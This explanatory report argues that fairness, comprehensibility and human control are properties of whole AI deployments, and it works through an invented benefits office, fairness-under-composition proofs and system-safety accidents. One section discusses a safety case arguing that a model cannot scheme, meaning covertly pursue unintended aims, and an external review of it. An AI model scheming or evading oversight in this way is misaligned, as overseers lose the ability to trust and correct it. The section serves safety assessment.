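# Fairness, comprehensibility and human control as properties of whole AI deployments

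## Models, AI systems and deployments

Most people encounter artificial intelligence (AI) through an organisation. A bank or a benefits office, for example, buys or builds software, has staff work with it, and runs it under laws, contracts and its own habits. The question of whether "the AI" is fair, understandable or under anyone's control is therefore ambiguous. It may concern the trained program, the software product around it, or the whole arrangement, including the staff and rules, and the answer can be different for each.

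A *model* is a trained component that turns inputs into scores, text or actions. An *AI system* is one or more models together with the surrounding software, such as the interface, filters, tools and logs. A *deployment* is an AI system in use, together with the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by it, and the rules that apply to them.

### A benefits office

An invented city office makes these terms concrete. The city pays a housing benefit to residents who meet certain legal conditions. A software company trained a model on past applications and sells the city a finished product. The company is the *provider*, the party that develops an AI system and supplies it. The city is the *deployer*, the party that uses the system in its own work. An application goes through four steps:

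1. A resident applies, and an online form or a clerk enters the application into the software.
2. The model scores the application for signs that the applicant does not meet the conditions. If the score passes a cut-off, the software shows a flag.
3. A caseworker reads the application, sees the flag if there is one, may ask for more documents, and then grants or refuses the benefit.
4. An applicant whom the caseworker refused may appeal, and a second official reviews the case.

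The flag is a *recommendation*. The caseworker's grant or refusal is the *final decision*. "Final" here means that a person rather than the model makes the decision, though an appeal can still overturn it. The caseworker is also an *overseer*, someone assigned to monitor the AI system and to correct, override or stop it.

The model in this office is only the trained formula that produces the score. The AI system adds the online form, the cut-off, the screen that shows the flag and the log of past cases. The deployment also includes the caseworkers, the number of files they must close each day, the benefit law, the appeal procedure, and the applicants, who may or may not know that they can appeal.

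### What others call an AI system

Other writers define these terms differently. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and its near-synonyms and 43 of "AI model", and found that many did not clearly distinguish models from systems.

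They propose that, for present-day neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds an interface and whatever configuration connects the parts. To decide whether something belongs to the model, they ask whether the system needs it to produce outputs, whether training changes it, and whether it usually stays fixed once the system is in use. A language model's numerical weights meet these criteria. A developer's standing instructions for a chatbot are not part of the model, however much they change the chatbot's behaviour, because they are text rather than trained parameters. By the same reasoning, the cut-off in the benefits office belongs to the AI system if someone sets it by hand, so the city can change who gets flagged without changing the model.

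Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese case of AlienChat, a chat application whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components added around the model had led it to produce the material.

There is fair agreement that a model needs additions before it becomes an AI system. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use "AI system" for an application that combines models with other components and that people can interact with, though they note that other definitions are not equivalent to theirs. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a model is not an AI system on its own and needs further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission concludes that an AI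 agent, a loose term for software that pursues tasks with little supervision, will typically count as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface.

California's SB 53, a bill on the safety protocols of AI developers, defined an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The EU and the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose texts are the source of most official definitions, use similar wording to define an AI *system*.

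Whether people can be part of an AI system is even less settled. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 OECD report that lists sensors, operational logic and actuators (the parts that act on the world) as the elements of an AI system. On a strict reading, software that computes credit scores is not a complete AI system, because it has no actuators. But the report's diagram allows sensors and actuators to be human, which would make the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan part of the system. The meaning of "deployment" also varies. The glossary of *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines it as the phase of a project in which a system goes into operation. In this report, it means the arrangement that exists once the system is in operation.

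### Errors and error rates by group

Most measures of a model's fairness start with a count of its mistakes. The model in the benefits office can make two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. These terms come from medical testing, where a "positive" result means the test detected the condition being tested for, even if that is bad news.

| | The model flags the application | The model does not flag it |
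|---|---|---|
| **The applicant qualifies for the benefit** | False positive | Correct (true negative) |
| **The applicant does not qualify** | Correct (true positive) | False negative |

A false positive puts a qualified applicant under suspicion, and a false negative lets an unqualified one through unnoticed. The *false positive rate* is the share of qualified applicants the model flags, or false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. The *false negative rate* is the share of unqualified applicants the model fails to flag, or false negatives divided by the sum of false negatives and true positives.

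To get *rates by group*, an analyst calculates the same shares separately for each group, such as applicants born in the country and applicants born abroad. A *disparity* is a difference between groups in a stated rate. The choice of rate matters because two groups can have the same false positive rate and quite different false negative rates, and a good overall accuracy figure can hide both. The analyst also needs to know who really qualified, and the office may never find this out for applications that nobody looked at closely.

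The table can also be used for final decisions. If "the caseworker refuses" replaces "the model flags", a false positive becomes a wrongful refusal. The rates for final decisions can differ from the rates for flags, because caseworkers sometimes disregard flags and sometimes refuse unflagged applications.

### Three readings of "the AI is fair"

Suppose the provider's brochure describes the product as fair. If this is a claim about the model, it is true when a chosen error rate, measured on stated test data at a stated cut-off, differs between groups by no more than a stated margin. An analyst can check this without visiting the office.

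The fairness of an AI system depends on what the software does before and after the model scores an application, as well as on the model itself. For example, the online form might reject foreign identity documents and mark those applications incomplete. The model would never receive them, so its error rates would stay as even across groups as before, but the system would treat applicants born abroad worse.

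Whether the deployment is fair depends on what happens to applicants: who gets the benefit, who waits, who has to produce more paperwork, and whose wrongful refusal gets corrected. Caseworkers might clear a flag with a quick phone call for some applicants and refuse others because of the same flag. The appeal form might exist in only one language. Neither fact would show up in a test of the model or the software.

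Conversely, a model with a clear disparity could be used in an office whose final decisions show none, because caseworkers investigate every flag carefully and discard the wrong ones. The wrongly flagged applicants would still have waited longer for their money, so whether the office is fair depends on whether fairness covers delays as well as refusals.

A *model-level property* is one that a speaker attributes to the model alone, and a *deployment-level property* is one that a speaker attributes to the deployment as a whole. Either kind of claim can be sound, but it is a mistake to show that a model has a property and then claim that the whole deployment has it.

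### Technologies, people and institutions

Academics call an arrangement like the benefits office a *sociotechnical system*, meaning that how it works depends on technologies, people and institutions together. *Socio-Technical Theory* (Abbas and Michael, 2023) traces the idea to researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, who studied British coal mining in the 1950s. They concluded that fitting the machinery and the organisation of the work to each other tends to work better overall than improving either in isolation.

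Philosophers of technology have since tried to say what such systems consist of. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe a system as a set of connected elements that function towards a shared goal. They note that systems can be identified at several scales, for example the banking system of the world, of a country, of one bank or of one branch. Setting the *system boundary* means deciding which scale to use and which people and things to include. They follow Kroes and colleagues (2006) in distinguishing three kinds of element: technologies, human agents and institutions.

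Here, an "institution" is a rule that shapes how people interact, not an organisation. The benefits office is an organisation, while the appeal procedure and the statute that sets the conditions for the benefit are institutions. Institutions can also be informal and rest on habit or culture, such as an unwritten understanding among caseworkers that nobody overrides a flag on a Friday afternoon. People can design some institutions, but many grow out of past dealings, which makes them easy to leave out of a technical specification.

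Van de Poel adds two blocks for systems that contain AI. *Artificial agents* are non-human agents that have no intentions but can adapt to inputs from their environment. *Technical rules* govern how artificial agents deal with each other and with other technology, much as institutions govern how people deal with each other. Kudina and van de Poel report that he added these blocks because older sociotechnical systems learned and adapted only through their human members, whereas with AI some of the technical parts can do so themselves.

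If the office's model retrains itself every month on the caseworkers' latest decisions, it is an artificial agent in van de Poel's sense. If its parameters stay fixed after training, as the OECD says they usually do, the case for a separate category is weaker, and the model looks more like ordinary technology that is hard to understand. A technical rule would be a line of code that stops the payment program from sending money while a flag is open. A caseworker can ignore an office rule and take the consequences, but the payment program just executes its code.

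Kudina and van de Poel call this whole assembly, including its people and institutions, an "AI system". In this report, the term for it is "deployment".

### The welfare-fraud example

Their main example is a government agency that uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud. They grant that fairness depends partly on the algorithm, for instance on whether it meets one of the fairness metrics in the research literature. They then argue in two steps that fairness cannot depend on the algorithm alone.

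The first step in the argument is that someone has to choose a fairness metric, because there are many and they conflict. Choosing well requires knowing which kinds of unfairness are a risk in this setting and which people depend most on the agency's decisions. This shows that context matters, but not yet that fairness is a property of anything larger than the model. A developer could study the agency, pick the right metric, satisfy it, and still call the model fair.

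Second, Kudina and van de Poel argue that the agency may treat people unfairly even with a well-chosen metric, because its treatment of them also depends on how civil servants and politicians behave and on the political mood about fraud. It matters whether staff can depart from the algorithm's advice, and whether the agency puts more weight on catching fraud or on avoiding unjust accusations. It also matters whether citizens can object, supply further evidence and appeal to someone independent. Even with the same algorithm and metric, changing any of these factors can turn an agency that corrects its false accusations into one that enforces them.

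The example is hypothetical, but it is enough to show that meeting a metric does not *settle* whether the office is fair. It does not show that metrics are pointless, how often real agencies with well-tested models are unfair, or how much of that unfairness comes from the staff and how much from the software.

*Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, takes this criticism further, arguing that formal definitions reduce fairness to a verifiable property of a system and leave out the social conditions that produce the results. This is a fair criticism of anyone who considers only the metric. But a verifiable property is still useful. Someone whom the model wrongly flags has reason to want its false positive rate known, even if the office using it has other problems.

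### Fairness, comprehensibility and controllability

Three properties of deployments need a first definition, which later refinements will complicate.

- *Fairness* is how far a deployment gives people the treatment they are entitled to, without loading its errors and burdens onto some groups for no good reason.
- *Comprehensibility* is how far a given person can understand the deployment well enough to do a given task, such as spotting an error or contesting a decision.
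- *Controllability* is how far people in the deployment can notice that it is going wrong and change or stop its behaviour in time.

Fairness, comprehensibility and human control may all be *emergent* properties of a deployment, meaning that they depend on how its parts interact and that checking each part alone cannot establish them.

Comprehensibility always depends on the person and the task. The provider's engineer may be able to explain exactly how the model weighs forty variables, but that doesn't help an applicant who needs to know that one payslip was missing and that she has until the end of the month to send it. Bengio and colleagues use "control" to mean monitoring a system and intervening where needed. Controllability is slightly different, because an office may have someone assigned to do this and still have poor controllability if the monthly report reaches her after the refusals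 have gone out or if only the provider can switch the flags off.

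## Emergent properties: why sound parts need not make a sound whole

The idea that a system can fail even when each of its parts works comes from engineering. In an MIT News interview, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, traces *system safety* to aerospace engineers who were building intercontinental missiles for the United States in the 1950s and treated safety as a property of the whole system. Critics of model-level testing in AI now use a version of their argument, and much of it also applies to fairness and control.

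### The argument

1. Whether a deployment harms people depends partly on how its parts interact.
2. A test of one part alone does not include those interactions.
3. Such a test therefore cannot establish, by itself, that the deployment is harmless.

The conclusion holds whenever the same test results could come from a harmless deployment and from a harmful one. Tests of parts can still be useful, and the interactions can still be understood. Sometimes the parts hardly interact. If forty street lamps each have their own power supply, an engineer can learn most of what she needs to know about the street from the failure rate of one lamp. Testing part by part works when each part behaves the same alone as it does among the others, and when its outputs do not affect its later inputs. A benefits office where caseworkers react to a model's flags, and where the model retrains on the caseworkers'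 decisions, meets neither condition.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common performance score for models). They call a property emergent if it has a compact description at the level of the composed system but an unnecessarily complex one at the level of components. This definition doesn't require the whole to be more than its parts and their interactions. Someone who knew both completely could in principle work out whether the whole was safe, but not from a list of the parts alone.

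Kroll and colleagues treat a model's scores on benchmarks for fairness, bias, safety or alignment as properties of a component. They think such scores are necessary for responsible design but deny that good scores establish safety. They apply this even to products in which one large model performs most of the functions, because such a model combines many components and human choices in what looks like a single part.

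The argument relies heavily on the claim that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Leveson bases the hazard analysis method in the *STPA Handbook* on this claim. The analyst looks for components that might fail, and also for unsafe interactions that can occur when no component has failed. Leveson told the trade magazine *Control* that such accidents are becoming more common, partly because of software. The argument does not depend on this trend, since one well-described accident is enough to show that they are possible.

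### An accident without a failed component

*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes the crash of an Airbus A320. The plane's thrust reversers turned engine thrust against the direction of travel to help it stop on the runway. Opening them in flight would be dangerous, so the software kept them shut until the plane had landed.

The software therefore needed a test for "landed". The test checked the load on each main landing gear strut, which had to reach 6.3 tons, and the speed of the wheels, which had to reach 72 knots. A plane meets such a test almost at once in an ordinary landing. But a plane that comes down on one side first, or whose wheels slide on a wet surface, can be on the runway without meeting it.

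On this landing, the software did not open the reversers until nine seconds after touchdown, and it prevented the pilots from opening them by hand before then. A plane rolling at a constant 130 knots would cover about 600 metres in that time. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire.

Thomas uses the crash to illustrate accidents in which no component fails. The software did what its specification required. The specification was itself a faulty part, because its definition of landing was too narrow, and one can redescribe nearly every accident of this kind in the same way. But the fault appears only when someone compares the specification with bad weather, the length of the runway and what pilots expect to be able to do. A tester who had only the software and its specification would have passed the software.

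Kroll and colleagues offer the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster as another example, but it fits less well. They report that the operators insisted they had followed procedure, and that investigators found no specific component failure. But they also report that engineers had changed parts of the control rods without adequate records and ran the reactor in ways its designers had not intended. If so, the specifications may no longer have described the parts.

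The organisational evidence is stronger. The plant delayed a planned safety test for many hours, into the night, to keep its power output high while nearby factories met their end-of-quarter quotas. The delay created a hazard that the late shift did not recognise. Tests of reactor components would not take factory production quotas into account.

### Two screening stages

For fairness, simple arithmetic can show the problem without an accident report. Suppose an office screens applications in two stages and an applicant has to pass both. An auditor tests each stage separately on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each stage passes 50 applicants from each group, so neither shows a disparity.

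In group A, both stages pass the same 50 people, so all 50 get through. In group B, passing one stage doesn't affect the chance of passing the other, so the second stage passes half of the 50 people who passed the first, and 25 get through. Group A's success rate is twice group B's, although both audits were accurate. This could happen if, for example, both stages rely on employment records that are complete for A and patchy for B, and different gaps cause people in B to fail at each stage.

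If two stages pass shares *a* and *b* of a group, the share that passes both is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative. If each stage passes half of a group, anywhere from 0% to 50% of the group can pass both. The audits therefore can't rule out a gap between groups of up to 50 percentage points in either direction. The auditor can measure the gap by following the same applicants through both stages, but not by doing more tests of either stage alone.

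Uneven stages can also combine to produce equal outcomes. Suppose the first stage passes 80% of group A and 40% of group B, the second passes 50% of A and 100% of B, and the results of the two stages are independent within each group. Then 40% of each group passes both stages. If a manager corrects the disparity in the first stage so that it passes 60% of each group, and the second stage stays the same, A's overall pass rate falls to 30% and B's rises to 60%.

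| | Stage 1, tested alone | Stage 2, tested alone | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even stages, group A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even stages, group B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uneven stages, group A | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Uneven stages, group B | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Stage 1 repaired, group A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Stage 1 repaired, group B | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The office with the uneven stages is fair only in the sense that both groups have the same success rate. Equal rates don't establish whether the office picks the right 40% of each group, or whether it matters that all of B's rejections come at the first stage while A's are spread over both.

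A common compromise is that sound parts are necessary for a sound whole but not sufficient. Kroll and colleagues take this view of verifying components. Yet they also cite research on organisations that sometimes maintain a strong safety record with components they know to be unreliable, because they actively manage the weaknesses. Sound parts are therefore usually a sensible aim, but not strictly necessary.

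Some developers already aim for fairness in a system's final output rather than in each component. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that making every component fair would not guarantee a fair output. It concerns AI systems in which a retriever fetches documents, a reranker orders them, and a language model writes an answer from them. The method changes only the reranker. The choice of component matters because if the retriever leaves a document out, no later stage can bring it back.

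### What Dwork and Ilvento prove

The general results come from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which mostly uses *individual fairness*, the requirement that people who are similar for a task have similar chances. Let D(u, v) be the distance between two people u and v for that task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1, and let p(u) be the probability that a classifier gives person u the good outcome. The classifier is individually fair if the difference between p(u) and p(v) is at most D(u, v) for every pair of people. Two equally qualified people are at distance 0, so they must have the same chance.

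Their theorem on competing tasks concerns settings such as online advertising, where several advertisers compete for one slot on a page. For any two tasks, except those whose distances are all 0 or 1, there are classifiers that are each fair alone but produce an unfair result when they compete, whatever rule decides who wins when both bid.

The proof is short when one advertiser always wins ties. Suppose a household-goods advertiser bids on person u with probability p(u), a jobs advertiser bids with probability q(u), and the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid. Then u sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − p(u)) × q(u). Take two people equally qualified for the job, so q is 0.8 for both. If the household-goods advertiser bids on the first with probability 0.5 and on the second with probability 0.1, the first sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40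 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The jobs advertiser treated them identically, and the household-goods advertiser may have had a legitimate reason to distinguish between them.

Dwork and Ilvento prove a similar result for repeated attempts at the same thing, such as applying to several colleges when one acceptance is enough. Suppose each college admits one student with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and this gap of 0.49 is fair given their qualifications. After two applications each, their chances of at least one acceptance are 0.75 and about 0.02. The gap has grown to about 0.73, which is more than the difference in their qualifications justifies. It would nearly close after hundreds of applications, as both chances approach certainty, but students do not apply to that many colleges.

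A further problem arises when applicants must meet several requirements together, because each requirement may use a different standard for which applicants are similar. In one example, a university admits ten students with identical academic records. Two can already pay, and the other eight need between a quarter and all of their tuition. The financial aid office cannot afford to help everyone, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability. Both offices have treated similar students equally by their own standards, but the two students with money can attend with or without aid, while the other eight can attend only if they are offered it.

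These existence theorems prove that fair parts *can* make an unfair whole in almost any setting of these kinds, so the fairness of the parts alone does not establish the fairness of the whole. They do not prove how often this happens or how unfair the whole becomes. Dwork and Ilvento think the problem is common in practice, and they cite field research on job advertisements that reached fewer women, partly because other advertisers valued women's attention more highly. They conclude that tests of components, without an understanding of the whole, cannot safely support either a positive or a negative verdict.

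*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends this to deployments made up of algorithms, people and procedures, and concludes that analysts must study bias in such a system as a whole, not in pieces. The extension is reasonable, since a caseworker, like an algorithm, grants or refuses applications with certain probabilities. But "not in pieces" is slightly too strong, because the auditor in the two-stage example needed the pieces as well as one fact about how they overlapped.

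Measuring the whole system can also mislead if the measure is a group average. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, a household-goods advertiser outbids a jobs advertiser for new mothers. The jobs advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisements, so it bids more for women in general. The extra advertisements go to women without children. The figures for men and women become equal, but new mothers still do not see the job advertisements.

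### People and models as a team

As with fairness, accurate parts do not guarantee an accurate whole. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, reviews research on groups of people and finds that, across many tasks, a group's performance does not correlate strongly with that of its individual members. Group performance depends on whether the members make different mistakes and whether the group can tell whom to believe.

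The same reasoning applies to a caseworker and a model. Say the caseworker gets 10 of 100 applications wrong. One model gets 5 wrong, all of them among her 10. Another gets 10 wrong, all on applications she gets right. The first model is more accurate, but with it she can never get more than 95 right. With the second she could get all 100 right if she always knew when to trust it. That is hard to know, and a pair without this knowledge may well do worse than its better member alone.

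Fazelpour also notes that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy but introduce errors in the very cases where staff had rightly learned to rely on it, so the team may perform worse with the improved model. For this reason, some researchers give up a little accuracy to keep a new version consistent with what its users expect. Fazelpour calls it a category mistake to judge a model's properties apart from the rest of the decision-making system. He adds that research on designing AI for group-level benefits is young compared with research on human groups, so the size of such benefits in ordinary offices is uncertain.

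### The dispute over whether safety is a model property

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They write mainly about misuse, and argue that a model can lack the context needed to recognise it. For example, a phishing email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the person requesting the email need not show the model. A model that refused every request that might be for phishing would have to refuse to write emails. They infer that defences against misuse must sit mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

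They allow more exceptions than their title suggests. They think the argument applies "less strongly" to bias and accidents. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong however they are used, so it makes sense to train the model to refuse to produce them. They originally listed intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed. The correction suggests a usable test: a harm belongs at the level of the model to the extent that the request and the output alone reveal it.

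Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with the essay *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with much of the argument but objects to blanket statements. By his title he means that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong in the AI system or its surroundings, and he thinks finding the best place for each takes skill.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where one can answer a safety question, while O'Keefe asks where one can usefully act. Better brakes make driving safer, but nobody can tell whether a journey will be safe by examining the brakes. One can therefore accept O'Keefe's point about interventions and still deny that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. The two sides do disagree about emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against misuse to lie "primarily" outside models.

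That disagreement depends on how much context a model has. A model asked to write a single email has very little. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a more capable AI system that might one day research a target, write the email, break into the account and cover its tracks. Such a system would have plenty of context, so training it to refuse would be a more effective defence. An attacker could respond by dividing the work into innocent-looking pieces. There is therefore still a case for defences outside the model, but it is weaker for AI systems that carry out whole tasks than for those that answer single questions.

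McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use two terms to separate these questions in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. "Downstream" safety, which traditional safety engineers assess, is the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. "Upstream" safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen an application, such as evade human control or give instructions for making weapons.

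### Claims that a model is incapable of harm

Upstream claims that a model cannot do something are the hardest case for the view that safety is never a property of the model. If such a claim is true, the model cannot do it in any setting or for any user, so the context seems irrelevant.

Google DeepMind has published an argument of this kind, a *safety case* for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Google DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Causing severe harm in this way, it argues, would require both a high degree of stealth and an awareness of its own situation. It then uses tests to show that the model does not have enough of at least one of these.

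*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who worked part-time for three months. They praise the safety case as unusually explicit and commend Google DeepMind for opening its tests to others. They also find that the safety case does not define severe harm. It does not specify whether the "model" includes the tools, memory and guardrails around it, which teams inside the company will use it and under what oversight, or how long the conclusion remains valid. The reviewers could not tell whether the company relied on the safety case in deciding to deploy or meant it only as research.

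Most of these gaps concern the deployment. A language model without tools may be unable to change any software, but the same model may be able to do so easily if it has access to a company's code. Even a claim that a model cannot do something must therefore describe what the model has access to.

The reviewers most directly challenge the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at hiding to cause it. The reviewers point to two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use, sent more than four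 million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents happened without anyone hiding anything, because the companies had access to a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed.

The CrowdStrike example is a good one. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because their own threshold for severe financial harm is $1 billion in losses, and Knight Capital's reported losses were less than half that. The two accidents show that whether being poor at hiding keeps a model from doing severe damage in a given deployment depends on the controls around it, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm.

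An inability claim therefore combines two claims. The first is that a model fails a stated set of tasks with stated tools. This is a finding about the model, and it holds wherever the tools are the same. The second is that a certain harm would require success at those tasks, which is a claim about the deployment. If both are well supported, the inability claim is about as strong as a model-level safety claim can be. Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan is too broad to cover inability claims, but they still depend on the claim about the deployment.

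### Conditional claims

The same division works for results other than inability. A model-level result holds for a deployment under stated assumptions about use, and stating those assumptions lets someone check them.

Dwork and Ilvento discuss two claims of this form. The first, from a 2012 paper by Dwork and other colleagues, is that if a fair classifier labels people and every later step depends only on the label, the outcome remains fair. The second is their own and concerns the advertising slot. They propose a procedure that randomly chooses an advertiser to consider each person, then runs that advertiser's fair classifier. This keeps the whole fair for each task without changing the classifiers or coordinating their training. However, fewer people get a positive result for each task than if its classifier ran alone. In both cases, testing the part is informative because the way the parts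 are combined is known and fixed.

In the benefits office, the provider might report that the model's false positive rate is the same for applicants born in the country and applicants born abroad. The same will hold for the rate of wrongful refusals if three assumptions are true:

- Every application reaches the model. The city can check this by counting, for each group, the applications that the online form rejects beforehand.
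- The provider's test data resemble the city's applicants. The city can compare the two for age, household type and kind of income, though a match on such features does not guarantee a match in error rates.
- Caseworkers refuse or grant on the basis of the flag alone. The log of flags and final decisions will show how often they depart from it.

The last assumption will usually be false, and a city may have good reasons to want it to be false. When an assumption fails, the provider's figure for the model is still correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about refusals, so the city has to measure refusals directly.

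The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when nobody checks whether evidence about a part still applies in a different system. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The subsystem in the MAX-8 differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. The evidence from the tanker may have been sound, but it applied to the MAX-8 only if the subsystem and its surroundings were alike in both aircraft, and they were not.

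A safety case's assumptions can also stop being true. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case point out that an AI product is more useful if it is aware of its situation and has some of the abilities behind stealth, so its developer will be working to increase the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. They recommend that a safety case describe what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

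Whatever its format, a conditional claim can list assumptions only about interactions that somebody foresaw, and many of the accidents Leveson studies come from unforeseen ones. This matters more when the stakes are higher or errors take longer to discover. A city that checks its three assumptions and also samples its refusals every month will discover most of what it missed, though some refusals will be delayed or wrongful in the meantime. Checking the listed assumptions is much less reassuring where the first unforeseen interaction could cause a catastrophe.

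## The system boundary and the duties of those inside it

A claim that the benefits office is fair is ambiguous until the speaker says what "the office" includes. At least four boundaries are reasonable. Each one in the table is wider than the one above it and suits a different question.

| What the boundary includes | The question it answers | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the score treat comparable applicants alike, whatever group they belong to? | A city choosing between products |
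| The model and the caseworkers | Do comparable applicants get the same decision? | The manager of the office |
| The model, the caseworkers and the appeal body | Whose wrongful refusals get corrected? | An ombudsman or an applicant's lawyer |
| All of these and the people deterred from applying | Does the benefit reach the people entitled to it? | The council or parliament that pays for it |

The verdict on fairness can change each time the system boundary moves. Suppose the model scores applicants born in the country and applicants born abroad equally well, but caseworkers distrust foreign payslips and refuse many qualified applicants born abroad. The appeal body reverses nearly all of these refusals. Meanwhile, other residents born abroad hear about the refusals and decide not to apply. The office is fair if the boundary includes only the model, unfair if it also includes the caseworkers,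 roughly fair apart from the delays once the appeal body is added, and unfair again once the deterred residents are counted.

So a wider boundary does not always reveal more unfairness, and it isn't always more useful. A finding about deterred residents does little to help a city choose between two products if it would hold for both. The evidence is also harder to find, because the office has a log of flags and decisions but no record of people who never applied. The city would have to look for them in a household survey or in tax records.

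*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) reviewed 310 articles and proposed that "algorithmic fairness" should cover whole decision processes, including their organisational side, and not only the algorithm's output. This definition covers the caseworkers and probably the appeal body, but it is harder to apply to people who never enter a decision process.

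### Five abstraction traps

Drawing a boundary is a form of *abstraction*, which in computing means describing something by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Programmers could not work without it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that research on fair machine learning has often ignored the wrong things, and describes five "traps".

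The *framing trap* is to leave out part of the system in which fairness is supposed to hold. For example, a vendor of risk scores might promise courts that certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk will keep the racial disparity in the treatment of defendants below some percentage. But judges see the score only as a recommendation. If they follow it only some of the time, the vendor's cut-offs are no longer the ones that apply in practice. If they depart from it in a biased way, the promise may be worthless.

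The *portability trap* is assuming that a tool that works in one setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators designed in France that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. A benefits model could fail similarly in a second city where most tenants are paid in cash.

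The *formalism trap* is mistaking a mathematical definition of fairness for its full meaning. Selbst and colleagues give the example of an employer who fires someone because of her race, which is illegal, whereas firing the same person for another reason is legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so no formula based only on outcomes can distinguish them.

The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a new tool changes the people around it. When two otherwise identical hospitals got CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could run the machines and interpret the results. A risk score might similarly lead judges to give more weight to locking up dangerous people than to rehabilitation, because the score measures only dangerousness.

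Finally, the *solutionism trap* is never considering whether to do without the technology. If most wrongful refusals in the benefits office came from a form that requires a document many tenants do not have, the city should rewrite the form, because a fairer model would not prevent those refusals.

Selbst and colleagues use arguments and illustrations to support the traps, but don't measure how often designers fall into them. They also go too far when they call it a category error to treat fairness as a property of a technical tool. Their own court example depends on the vendor's promise having a definite meaning. The promise may hold if judges follow the score and fail if they don't, so it is conditional rather than meaningless. Their more modest practical advice is to draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and to make clear which parts a fairness guarantee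 covers.

The boundary can also end up in a contract. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, studied a tender in which the Dutch public employment service, UWV, sought a supplier for software to match jobseekers with work. They concentrated on the six documents, out of 17, that dealt with system requirements, and looked for gaps in four "frames": the algorithm, its day-to-day operation, the organisation around it, and the laws and norms that apply. They found a gap in each:

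- The tender set no measure of performance and no minimum standard.
- It provided for caseworkers to give feedback on bad matches, but left unclear whether they would see why the software had made a match.
- It specified no way for jobseekers to complain.
- It cited data-protection law but not anti-discrimination law.

The supplier could have met every requirement in the tender without building anything to detect discrimination. Still, the software did not exist yet, so nobody could say whether it discriminated. UWV may also have a complaints procedure already, and anti-discrimination law applies whether or not a tender cites it.

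### When to stop widening

If the system boundary isn't fixed, anyone who dislikes a finding can redraw it. A critic who learns that the office refuses both groups equally often can point to the people who never applied, then to the city's rents, then to the schools that left some residents unable to fill in the form. A defender faced with a disparity in refusals can reply that the appeals, the courts or the next election will correct it. If both can keep moving the boundary indefinitely, no evidence can count against either of them. A claim about a model at a stated cut-off does not have this problem.

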